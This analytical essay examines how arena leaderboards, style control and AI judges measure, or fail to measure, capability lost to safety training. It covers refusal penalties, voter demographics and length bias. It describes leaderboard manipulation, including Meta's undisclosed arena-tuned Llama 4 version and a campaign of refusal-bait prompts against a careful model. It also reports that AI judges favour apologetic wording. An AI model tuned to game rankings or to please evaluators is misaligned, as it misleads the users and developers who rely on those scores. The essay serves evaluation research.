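Changing the mix of prompts can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a careful model wins 52% of its battles against a rival when it answers and 17% when it refuses. If it refuses 2.66% of prompts, it wins 51.1% overall and leads by about 7 Elo points. If it refuses 10%, it wins 48.5% and trails by about 10. The two models tie when it refuses 5.7%.

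Model rankings change with the subject even when refusals aren't the issue. Jung and colleagues ranked the models in each of 53 broader categories and compared each ranking with the overall one. The correlation was over 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. A language model's explanation for those wins was correctness and precision with structured data. In mathematics, MiniMax M1 rose from 19th place to first.

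The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for a company that wants a model for data processing. It is also a poor measure of how much safety training reduced Claude's usefulness, since much of Claude's gap to the leaders disappears on a different set of legitimate tasks. The operators can reweight the votes to represent another mix of tasks, but only if they know which mix they want.

### What easy prompts miss

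The mix of prompts can also hide a loss of skill. For example, if safety training has made a model worse at difficult mathematics, votes on film recommendations won't show it.

LMSYS showed in 2024 that the gap between two models can depend on the topic of the prompts. It compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, a lead of 585 rating points, but only 53.3% on film recommendations, a lead of 23. The samples are small and the judge may have been biased towards a model from its own family, but either is unlikely to explain such a large difference between topics.

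Few of the prompts that visitors write are very hard. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* describes a tag for prompts that seem to require an expert's knowledge or reasoning, and 5.5% of all prompts receive it. LMArena tested whether these prompts separate models better by comparing the scores of the top 30 models in each group of prompts, using equal numbers of votes. The scores spanned 56 points on prompts of all kinds, 66 on hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts.

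Suppose two models are evenly matched until safety training damages one of them, so that it wins only 35% of battles on expert prompts but still wins half of the rest. On expert prompts alone, its score would be 108 points lower than the other model's. But expert prompts make up only 5.5% of battles, so its overall win rate would fall by 0.8 percentage points (0.055 × 0.15), which lowers its overall score by less than 6 points. That is smaller than the margin of error for a model with 8,000 votes. An undamaged model would lose about as much by refusing 2.4% of prompts on ethical grounds.

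Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs a rival ranking called SEAL Showdown. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) compares three Claude models with and without "extended thinking", which lets a model work through a problem at length before answering. The thinking versions did better on difficult prompts, but there were too few of these to affect the result. In the overall ranking, the thinking versions scored 26 to 42 points below the others.

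That ranking adjusts for loading time. Voters tended to prefer slower answers, so the adjustment lowers the scores of slow models. Without any adjustments for style or speed, two of the three pairs tied, and in the third the thinking version ranked two places below the non-thinking version. If safety training had removed exactly the skill that extended thinking adds, these votes would not have shown a loss.

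Voters can also miss mistakes. Jung and colleagues used two AI models to check the answers to 2,143 mathematical questions with a definite solution. Both answers were right in 67% of the battles, and voters still chose a winner in 56% of those. When only one answer was right, voters chose it 74% of the time. They tended to choose the wrong answer when the formulas were complex or precision mattered, as in questions about taxes and discount rates.

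These figures suggest that a loss of mathematical skill might lower a model's score only slightly. If safety training made a model fail a tenth of the math problems it used to solve, and its rivals still solved them, the new failures would affect about 0.7% of battles, because about 7% of prompts are mathematical. If a right answer beats a wrong one 74% of the time and loses the rest, the model's score would fall by 1.2 points. If the other 26% were all ties, it would fall by 1.8 points.

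Early votes also understated the gap between strong and weak models. LMSYS had two graduate students rejudge the answers in a sample of 160 battles, checking facts with a search engine. Arena visitors had given GPT-4 Turbo a win rate of 81% against Llama 2 13B, a lead of about 254 points. The students gave it 89% and 87%, or leads of about 370 and 330. LMSYS attributes most of the difference in agreement between crowd and experts to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

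Even an error that everyone could see may lose a model few votes. Fradkin and colleagues had an AI judge score each response for accuracy from 0 to 10. They estimate that an average voter prefers a response scored 10 to an otherwise identical one scored 7 only 57% of the time. The figure rises to 73% when the scores are 7 and 3. Votes are therefore better at detecting a large drop in a model's accuracy than a small one.

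Greetings add noise to the votes. Two replies to "hi there" differ little in quality, yet voters picked a winner in 79% of these battles. Such votes move the two models' scores closer together, regardless of how safety training changed either model.

### Who votes

Much less is known about the voters than about their prompts. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, but it did not base this on a survey. Arena appears to have published no breakdown of its voters by age, sex or occupation.

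*Search Arena* (2025) covers a version of the arena for models that search the web. Its 11,650 users had internet addresses in 136 countries, with 18.7% in the United States, 9.9% in Russia, and between 5% and 6% each in Germany and China. English accounted for 56.4% of prompts and Russian for 11.4%. These users may differ from visitors to the main text arena, but the share of English there was similar in mid-2025, at slightly more than half, down from 77% in the data up to January 2024. The voters who produced the 2025 scores are thus a different population from those in Pasch's data, and may not punish refusals to the same extent.

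LMArena's occupational rankings rely on a language model that assigns each prompt to fields such as law or medicine. They don't show what voters do for a living, since a patient's question about a rash counts under medicine just as a dermatologist's would. The expert tag has the same weakness. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes these prompts as coming from "expert users", but the labelling model is given only the prompt.

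A few people vote far more than the rest. In a set of votes released in 2023, only 115 of 13,383 users took part in at least 25 battles. They wrote an average of 59 different prompts each, and one wrote 380. The site, redesigned in 2025, lets visitors continue a conversation with a new pair of models after each vote, and one conversation produced 118 votes. About 30% of votes in that period came from these follow-up rounds, and all of them count towards the scores.

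LMArena found that including the follow-up rounds lowered the scores of every Gemini model and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In these rounds, both new models receive the previous winner's answer as part of the conversation. A careful model may therefore have to continue a conversation in which another model has already complied with a risky request. It is not known how this affects the rate of refusals or voters' reactions to them.

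### Do voters want the same model?

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked the models separately for each of those 115 active users and compared each personal ranking with the ranking from all users. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.43 with the Elo method and 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, under which 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that a single ranking is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

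The data can't support so strong a conclusion. With 59 battles among 20 models, each model appears in about six. A win rate based on six battles has a margin of error of about 40 percentage points, so the personal rankings would differ widely even if all 115 people had identical tastes. Gârbacea and colleagues test whether the average correlation differs from zero. It would be more useful to compare it with the average correlation among simulated voters who all share the average taste, which would show how much disagreement chance produces.

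The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 is also suspicious, because both figures come from the same votes, so differences in taste can't explain it. The researchers suggest that the Bradley-Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences, but it is also unstable with so few battles. A language model that has won every battle has no finite best-fitting score, because raising its score always improves the fit. Unbeaten records are common when a language model has been in only a few battles.

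The paper offers some evidence that users' preferences really differ. A program given a user's topics and writing style predicted personal Elo ratings with 35% less error than a guess based on the average user. However, the researchers tested the program on only 18 people and chose its design by how well it did on those same people, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

Fradkin and colleagues use 115,396 battles to estimate how much tastes vary across voters, then simulate users with those tastes instead of ranking models for individuals. Of the ten models compared, the one that best suited the average user was not the best for 53% of the simulated users. About 16% gave no weight to accuracy as the AI judge scored it. The average voter slightly disliked tentative wording, but the estimated spread implies that roughly 37% liked it. The method treats every battle as if it came from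 a new person, so it may mistake changes in one person's preferences for differences between people.

The refusal penalty may hide similar differences. An average of 0.35 of a win lost per refusal would arise if everyone disliked refusals to the same moderate degree, or if 70% of voters always voted against a refusal in battles they would otherwise have split evenly and the other 30% didn't mind at all. In the second case, a developer could keep its careful model for the people who accept refusals without losing any wins among them.

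### Voters whose backgrounds are known

Scale AI knows more about who votes in SEAL Showdown. The voters are its own contributors, who can use many models for free through an internal chat application. Scale AI verifies their identities, allows each of them one account, and takes their education and occupation from their résumés. While someone is using a model for their own purposes, the application occasionally offers a comparison between that model and another, with both names hidden. The user can decline before seeing the answers. After voting, the user sees the names and a suggestion to switch to the winner.

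The September 2025 report describes users at that time:

| Characteristic | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 58.2% |
| Aged 55 or over | 7.4% |
| In Asia | 32.3% |
| In North America | 25.0% |
| In Europe | 20.4% |
| In Africa | 8.6% |
| High school education or less | 5.1% |

The report doesn't break down users by sex. Its own definitions don't support its claim that more than half of users hold an advanced or professional degree. The "professional" group, 35.3% of users, includes people with a bachelor's degree who work in a professional field. Only the 21.3% in the "graduate" group have, or are studying for, a doctorate or similar degree.

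Scale AI considers these users casual rather than enthusiasts because about 60% took part in three or fewer battles. Votes are less concentrated than among the early arena's most active users, since people with fewer than 20 battles account for 95.3% of the activity. But someone who votes rarely isn't necessarily a typical chatbot user. These people had signed up to work for an AI data company, and nearly nine in ten had attended college.

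Coding makes up 12.4% of their prompts, about half its share on Arena, and most prompts need no more than a high school or undergraduate education to answer. This mix may be closer to everyday use, but it makes the ranking even less sensitive to a loss of advanced skills. The setting may also change how refusals affect the ranking, because users choose their own model for ordinary conversation and can leave one whose refusals annoy them before the next comparison.

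Scale AI does not share the votes behind its rankings, so outsiders cannot use them to measure the refusal penalty as Pasch did with Arena's votes. The company could measure the penalty itself and break the result down by age, country and profession.

### Do groups differ over caution?

Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI showed in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* that profession affects which models people prefer. Across 108,176 battles, adding the voter's profession to the rating model improved its predictions by more than chance would explain, even after they accounted for the topic of the prompt. In 32,535 battles about coding, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models higher than other voters did.

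Profession seems to have a fairly small effect on average. Judging by the published test statistic and the number of battles, it typically changes a model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points, or 14 points of score. With topic held constant, the change is about 1.5 percentage points, or 10 points of score. These are rough conversions, and the effect on particular models can be larger.

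People in different professions also ask different questions. High-difficulty prompts made up 61.2% of those medical professionals wrote about medicine and 50.7% of those legal professionals wrote about law. Gu and colleagues found that health workers asked disproportionately about surgery and the treatment of severe psychiatric disorders, while other users asked more about exercise and sleep. A model trained to be cautious about medical questions could therefore frustrate a doctor far more often than an office worker, even if both disliked refusals equally.

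None of this shows whether groups react differently to the same refusal. The PRISM ratings are better suited to that question because the project also recorded participants' backgrounds and values. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that people who valued safety more did not rate cautious wording higher, but that result comes from comparing people by their stated priorities, not by age, sex or country.

Other comparisons suggest that it matters who votes. Clinicians may have penalized refusals less than arena visitors did, and participants from five countries preferred agreeable answers less strongly than Chatbot Arena voters did. The prompts and models also differed in both cases, so the voters may not be the reason for these differences.

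On political questions, an average can hide disagreement among voters. Jung and colleagues looked at 81 battles on disputed questions in which one response took a side, the other presented several viewpoints, and the voter picked a winner. The response that took a side won 54% of them, which is not reliably different from half. Voters may not have cared, or those who agreed with the response may have cancelled out those who didn't. In the second case, the result would depend on who voted. A developer that trains its model to stay neutral could then lose votes in a crowd that leans one way but not in a divided one, even though the model behaves identically in both.

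### Votes meant to move the ranking

Some voters may be trying to help a particular model. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to do this on about 100,000 released Arena votes covering 55 models. Dishonest voting raised models by up to 20 places, even though many of the votes were on matchups between other models. Models rose by up to 15 places when the leaderboard included extra copies of a third model that often loses to the favoured model but beats its competitors.

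Choosing the prompts worked nearly as well and required no dishonest votes. A manipulator can ask questions in a language or subject in which the favoured model excels and vote for the better answer every time. Extra battles in Hungarian moved the model Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. Combining chosen prompts with extra copies of other models raised a model by up to 45 places.

The same method could be used against a careful model. An opponent could keep sending requests that the model refuses and its rivals answer, and vote honestly for the answers. The model would lose battles it would otherwise have split evenly, and would drop about 3.5 points for every 1% of its battles that came from the campaign. Software that looks for suspicious voting would find little, because other visitors also tend to vote against refusals.

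LMSYS's first attempt to detect abnormal users, in 2024, often missed even crude cases. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of 25 people who had sent repetitive or meaningless prompts and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal users.

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes needed to raise a model's rank grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. In their data, gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes. For ethical reasons, they did not try their methods on the live site. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so the same gains there might take up to 100,000 manipulated votes. Its smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the test data and would be much easier to manipulate.

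## How length, formatting and tone distort the comparison

Voters tend to prefer longer answers. Scale AI found that on SEAL Showdown, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. Voters also like neat formatting and a friendly tone, so a model that writes briefly and plainly can score lower than an equally capable one. If it is also the more careful of the two, people may mistakenly attribute its lower score to safety training.

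### How style control works

Arena's answer to this problem is style control, which separates the effect of an answer's appearance from the model's score. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it with four features: the length of the answer in tokens, and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. (Models produce the last three with Markdown, a set of simple marks that the site displays as formatting.) Each feature adds a column to the regression, and the predicted result of a battle becomes

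P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB + γ1·z1 + γ2·z2 + γ3·z3 + γ4·z4))

Here βA and βB are the strengths of the two models before conversion to Arena points. Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and the matching γ is that feature's weight. The computer fits the strengths and weights together, using the same penalty as before.

The fit can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because each model's answers vary in length. If models win more often when they write the longer answer, the fit attributes that advantage to length. A model's score then estimates how it would do against opponents whose answers matched its own in length and formatting.

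LMSYS measures each difference in proportion to the total:

z = (A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value)

| Answer A | Answer B | Calculation | Length difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 520 tokens | −20 / 1,020 | −0.02 |
| 20 tokens | 40 tokens | −20 / 60 | −0.33 |
| 30-token refusal | 600-token answer | −570 / 630 | −0.90 |

Twenty extra tokens barely change the length of a long answer but can double that of a very short one. The length measure can't go below −1, and a brief refusal compared with a full answer scores close to that minimum. LMSYS then normalises the features so their weights can be compared, which usually means dividing each feature by its standard deviation.

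### The first results

LMSYS applied the method to the leaderboard in August 2024 and found that length mattered far more than formatting. The last column below shows the weights converted into Arena points, assuming one unit is one standard deviation.

| Feature | Weight | Arena points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 |

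An answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the time. When the regression leaves out length, the weight for lists rises to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists.

The adjustment changed several models' ranks:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
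| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

LMSYS set out to explain why Claude ranked lower than people's experience of it suggested, and style was evidently part of the reason. Anyone who blamed Claude 3 Opus's 16th place on its caution would have been attributing the effect of its plain formatting to safety training.

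Controlling for formatting moved Claude 3 Opus further than controlling for length did, even though length had a much larger weight. Controlling for a feature changes a model's rank only if the model differs from its rivals on that feature, and a small weight can matter when many models have nearly equal scores. LMSYS says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change. On hard prompts, it rose from fourth to third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to 11th.

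Scale AI found a similar pattern on its own site in September 2025. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Claude Opus 4 from sixth to third. Controlling only for formatting moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. The service that supplied o3's answers did not consistently format them in Markdown, and Scale AI had shown them unchanged, so o3 lost votes for a reason unrelated to its skill or safety training.

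### How Arena uses style control now

Arena's text leaderboard now applies style control by default, according to October 2026 records from LLM Reference, a site that tracks model scores. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control, so anyone can see how much the adjustment changes a model's score.

The default has varied between leaderboards. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently. For ordinary chat, LMArena found that the style weights were fairly stable over time in its mid-2025 data.

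Arena also uses extra columns to correct for things other than style. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its one-model conversations into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Since May, Arena has used two more columns to correct for these effects in the text, vision, search and document rankings.

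### Tone and emoji

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added controls for emoji and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from very negative (angry or sarcastic) to very positive (extremely enthusiastic). When they controlled for emoji and tone as well as style, Claude 3.7 rose noticeably, while Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell.

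Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, a lead of 98 points, but that comparison doesn't account for which models wrote the answers or how long they were. The regression accounts for both, and its weights for tone (+0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral) are small compared with the weight for length (0.238). Cheerfulness therefore probably explains only a small part of the 98 points. Emoji had almost no effect, with a weight of −0.004.

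Answers with a negative tone did worst, but very negative ones beat them 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because voters prefer a chatbot that plays along with requests such as "Roast me" to one that deflects. If so, some of the apparent preference for a certain tone comes from voters penalizing chatbots that decline the request.

Honesty training can also affect tone, since a model that admits doubt sounds less sure. Caoui found that arena voters in 2024 and 2025 strongly disliked tentative answers, and that OpenAI's and Google's models had become more assertive over time while Anthropic's had stayed about the same. A company in Anthropic's position could lose votes because its rivals began to sound more confident.

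### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it promoted the arena result of an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model that it had tuned for the arena. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, that version ranked second, but dropped to fifth with style control on.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. But Meta hadn't made clear that the result did not apply to the public version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the arena's operators said Meta should have disclosed that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of its battles, added the public version to the site and tightened their policy.

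Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a company that wants a score for a model it is about to release to confirm in writing that the version tested is identical to the version released. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be retested.

Voters rated the experimental version of Maverick far above the public one. In LMArena's *Arena-Rank* scores for votes from April to July 2025, calculated without style control, the experimental version had 1,067 points and a preview of Grok 3 had 1,071. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked the same Grok preview 158th and the public Maverick 260th, eight places below Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from the previous generation.

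Ranks are a crude measure, especially when they come from different dates, but style control seems to have removed only a small part of the experimental version's advantage. The rest came from things that the four features don't measure. Tone was one of them, since controlling for sentiment lowered the model's rank further, and some of its answers may also have been better. In any comparison between a careful model and a less careful one, the difference in their style-controlled scores can likewise include the effect of a more appealing tone.

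### A refusal is short because it refuses

Style control works best when a developer could change the style without changing the substance. A wordy model can usually give the same help in fewer words, so it makes sense to discount the votes it gains through length.

When safety training leads a model to decline a request, the model writes two sentences instead of a page because it is refusing. The visitor gets no help and votes for the other answer. Since refusals are both unhelpful and short, a regression that includes length but not refusals will attribute some of the lost vote to shortness.

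In statistics, a confounder influences both the supposed cause and the result, and controlling for it removes a false effect. A mediator is a step through which the cause produces the result, so controlling for it removes part of a real effect. LMSYS describes length as a confounder, but acknowledges that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. When the question is what a model loses through safety training, the length of a refusal is a mediator.

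In an invented example, two models are equally good and write answers of equal length, but the careful one refuses 5% of prompts in 30 tokens while its rival answers them in 600. The careful model wins 50% of comparisons when it answers and 15% when it refuses, counting ties as half a win. Its overall win rate is 48.25%, which puts it about 12 Elo points behind.

Now add length to the regression, with the weight of 0.249 that LMSYS found. Suppose that the standard deviation of the length difference is 0.3, which would make a typical longer answer nearly twice as long as its rival. The refusal is then three standard deviations shorter than the answer. The regression expects any response that short to win only 32% of the time against an equally strong model, so it holds the careful model responsible only for the fall from 32% to 15%. The gap in the scores shrinks to about 6 points. (With a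 standard deviation of 0.25 or 0.4, it would be about 5 or 7.)

| What the regression includes | Careful model's deficit | What the deficit measures |
|---|---|---|
| Models only | 12 points | All the votes lost |
| Models and length | 6 points | Votes lost beyond those expected from a short response |
| Models, length and refusals | 0 points | Votes lost when the model answers |

The penalty is half as large in the second row, even though voters behaved the same way. The adjustment assumes that extra words would help a refusal as much as they help an answer, but a 600-token refusal still wouldn't give the visitor what she asked for.

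The error can also affect other models' scores. If refusals are short and usually lose, the regression overestimates how much length helps a response win, so it subtracts too many points from models that write long, useful answers. About 6% of the responses in Pasch's data were refusals, which is enough to affect the estimated weight on length but probably not to explain most of it.

Warnings, unlike refusals, make answers longer. Adding a 40-token warning to a 200-token answer makes it 0.09 longer on LMSYS's measure. Under the same assumptions, style control attributes a 13-point advantage to the extra length in that battle and lowers the model's score if the advantage doesn't appear. If the model added such warnings to 1% of its answers, its score would change by only about 0.1 points. But style control can evidently make a careful model look better or worse, depending on whether it refuses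 or adds warnings.

### Adding a column for refusals

LMSYS mentions that the regression could also include words associated with refusal as a feature. A simple version would be 1 if only the left-hand model refused, −1 if only the right-hand one did, and 0 otherwise. The regression would then estimate the average penalty for refusing separately, and the scores would instead measure how good each model is when it answers.

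That is closer to measuring the capability lost to safety training than anything else on the leaderboard, but the scores would still reflect how voters feel about warnings and tone. They also wouldn't measure the model's skill on the prompts it refuses. If a model declined every difficult chemistry question, its score would depend on the easier ones and wouldn't reveal a loss of skill in advanced chemistry.

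A single column also adjusts for over-refusals and intended refusals in the same way. A developer who looked only at this score could make the model refuse far more often without seeing the score fall. The number of refusals of each kind would have to appear beside the score.

Most of what such an analysis needs is already public. LMArena has released 140,000 conversations from 2025 with the length and formatting of each answer, and its *Arena-Rank* code can fit statistical models with extra variables. Pasch's classifier could identify the refusals, although someone would first have to check it on newer language models.

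### What a randomised test would add

LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. The regression uses answers as the models wrote them, and long answers may be better for reasons it doesn't measure. In LMSYS's example, a model sets out its reasoning step by step, which makes the answer longer and may also make it more accurate. If so, the regression would attribute the effect of accuracy to length.

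Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 battles from 2025 using eleven style features, without the models' identities. Word count was the strongest predictor, but its weight was 0.58 in battles between models of very different strength and only 0.14 when the models' overall win rates were within 5 percentage points of each other. Much of the apparent preference for length therefore seems to be a preference for stronger models, which also write more. Arena's regression already includes each model's strength, so this problem should affect it less, but a single strength estimate per model can't account for a model putting more effort into some answers than others.

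Liu's conclusion that the arena has become "a beauty pageant" among the top models goes beyond the evidence. In close battles, predictions based on style ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based on the models' identities did worse, at 53%, but that was almost inevitable because Liu had selected battles between models with similar win rates.

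A randomised test could settle what voters are responding to. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials on length and formatting, but the sentiment study the following year was observational too. To test formatting, the site could randomly choose whether to display the headers, lists and bold text in a model's finished answer. The words would stay the same, so any difference in win rate would come from the formatting. If bold text adds only 3 points, detecting the effect would take more than 40,000 battles, whereas a few hundred might be enough for an effect as large as the one attributed to length.

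Length is harder to test because cutting an answer in half usually removes some of its content. The researchers would have to write a long and a short version with the same facts and have someone check that the short one left out nothing useful.

Refusals would be easier to test, since a refusal can be padded without giving the visitor any more help. The site could randomly show a short or a long version of the same refusal, with the same reasons in both. That would help explain why longer refusals did somewhat better in Pasch's data. If the padded refusals won no more votes than the short ones, voters would not be punishing refusals for being short, and the 6 points that style control removed in the invented example should be added back to the careful model's deficit.

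## When an AI judge replaces the human voter

Researchers who develop a new safety training method can rarely test it with human votes on an arena. Their model is usually an unreleased experiment, often one of many variants, and each variant would need thousands of votes. Detecting a 21-point gap between two versions of a model takes roughly 2,000 direct battles, and a 7-point gap takes about 20,000.

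Human votes are too slow and expensive for early development, so developers ask another language model to pick the better answer, according to *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's tests, 1,000 verdicts from such an AI judge cost $0.25 to $4.16. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reports that many papers on new training methods rely mainly or entirely on AI judges.

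### Three automatic tests

The best-known tests of this kind are MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Each has a fixed list of prompts. Only AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard normally compare the model's answers with a baseline, a set of answers that another model wrote in advance.

| Test | Prompts | Baseline | Original judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories | None in the usual mode | GPT-4 | Marks from 1 to 10 |
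| AlpacaEval | 805 single instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, adjusted for length |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena | GPT-4, March 2023 version | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts | o3-mini for the hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | Win rate with style control |

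AlpacaEval's judge picks the better answer by replying with a single letter. The score uses the probability the judge assigned to each letter, so a near-even choice counts for less than a confident one.

Arena-Hard's judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the two answers with its own. It chooses one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A strong preference counts as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win.

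All of these tests were still in use in 2026, though researchers often substitute newer judges. The choice of judge can affect the rankings because judges tend to favour models from their own family. *RLBFF* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave all of the top seven places on Arena-Hard v2.0 to OpenAI models. It placed Gemini 2.5 Pro only slightly above GPT-4.1 mini, although human voters ranked them 1st and 34th. Gemini 2.5 is now the official judge, but GPT-4.1 remains the default in the code.

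The prompts also limit what a test can show about safety training. Yorke (2026) reports in *Behind Aggregate Scores* that the hard prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0 include 253 about coding and 247 about mathematics, and no others. Models have little reason to refuse these, so two versions of a model could score the same even if one refuses far more of what arena visitors ask.

### How often judges and voters agree

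In an early MT-Bench result recounted in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result helped make AI judges popular.

Recent studies found lower agreement. In *DSArena* (2026), a study of AI agents that analyse data, three current AI judges agreed with human votes on 66% to 67% of 500 comparisons and ranked the agents differently. Lushtaku and colleagues tested judges on arena votes from 2025 and found a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of at most 0.17, not far above chance. But when the researchers judged 200 prompts, their own kappa was only 0.2. People also disagree about these answers, which came from strong, closely matched models.

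Disagreements between an AI judge and human voters over single battles can cancel out over many battles. To test how much they do, Lushtaku and colleagues replaced the human votes in 2,000 battles with an AI judge's verdicts and recalculated the scores of 20 models. Even their best method missed the human-based scores by an average of 54 points. Some of that error is due to chance, since each model took part in a couple of hundred battles at most. Still, a method with errors that large can't measure a 20-point drop from safety training.

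### Verdicts on refusals

An AI judge could agree with people on most prompts and still treat refusals differently. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, tested this by giving two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, the 49,938 battles from the earlier study of refusals. Each judge received the prompt and the two anonymous responses, and chose the better one or a tie. The last column below converts the regression results into Arena points, counting a tie as half a win.

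| Response | Who judged | Won | Lost | Tied | Change in chance of winning, with controls | Arena points lost per 1% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | People | 8% | 51% | 41% | −32 points | 2.1 |
| Ethical refusal | GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | −12 points | 0.6 |
| Ethical refusal | Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | −23 points | 1.4 |
| Technical refusal | People | 16% | 46% | 39% | −20 points | 1.2 |
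| Technical refusal | GPT-4o | 27% | 59% | 14% | −20 points | 1.3 |
| Technical refusal | Llama 3 70B | 24% | 66% | 9% | −29 points | 1.9 |

(The human penalty for ethical refusals is slightly smaller than in Pasch's first study, which used more controls.)

Both AI judges were more lenient than people towards ethical refusals. Neither was more lenient towards technical refusals, and Llama was harsher than people. People judged ethical refusals more harshly than technical ones, while both AI judges were harsher on technical refusals.

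GPT-4o judged ethical refusals substantially more favourably than people did. Pasch emphasises that they won nearly four times as often with GPT-4o, but this ratio exaggerates the difference because the AI judges declared far fewer ties. In comparisons without refusals or disclaimers, 31% of people's verdicts were ties, compared with 9% of GPT-4o's and 3% of Llama's. If a tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals had a win rate of 28.5% with people, 34.5% with Llama and 40.5% with GPT-4o.

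Suppose safety training makes a model refuse, on ethical grounds, 5 more prompts in every hundred that its rivals answer. The model would lose about 10 points with human voters, 7 with Llama as the judge and 3 with GPT-4o. A paper could therefore truthfully report that its method barely changed an AI-judged win rate, even though the same model could drop noticeably on a human arena.

If the training teaches a model to admit ignorance, Llama would instead overstate the votes the model loses. Llama's two errors nearly cancel for a model that refuses at the average rates in Pasch's data, which are 2.7% of prompts on ethical grounds and 3.2% on technical ones. Such a model would lose about 9.5 points whether people or Llama judged it, and about 6 if GPT-4o did. An AI-judged win rate therefore can't replace a human one unless someone has checked how that judge treats each kind of refusal.

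### Why are the judges more lenient?

Pasch suggests that developers train models to value safe behaviour, so the models rate it highly when they act as judges, but the study didn't test this explanation. Another possible explanation is that the human voter wanted the answer and didn't get it, whereas the judge is assessing a response to someone else's request. But a voter who gets a technical refusal doesn't get an answer either, and the judges rated those refusals no more favourably than people did.

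A small comparison in *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models can refuse more sensitively, is also evidence against the second explanation. Two human raters and an AI judge scored the same 50 responses. They largely agreed on which responses were refusals, but the judge's scores for psychological grounding averaged 0.56 points higher than one rater's and 0.94 points higher than the other's. The raters hadn't asked the questions either, so having no stake in the answers doesn't explain the judge's higher scores.

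Judges may also be reacting to the wording of a refusal. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) had 11 judges compare unsafe or sensitive responses with copies that differed only in an added opening apology, and decide which was safer. The correct verdict was always a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo, the original judge for AlpacaEval and the first Arena-Hard, the apologetic copy's wins exceeded its losses by 97 percentage points. The margin was 83 points for GPT-4o and 66 for Llama 3 70B, while Command R favored the version without the apology by 49.

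The effect was smaller when the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding the apology to all of one model's responses raised its win rate by 13 points with GPT-4o as the judge and 6 with Llama. These judges assessed safety, not overall quality, so the figures don't apply directly to Arena-Hard. They do suggest that a judge may favor a response for its apology even when the model goes on to comply.

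### Does the gap persist in newer judges?

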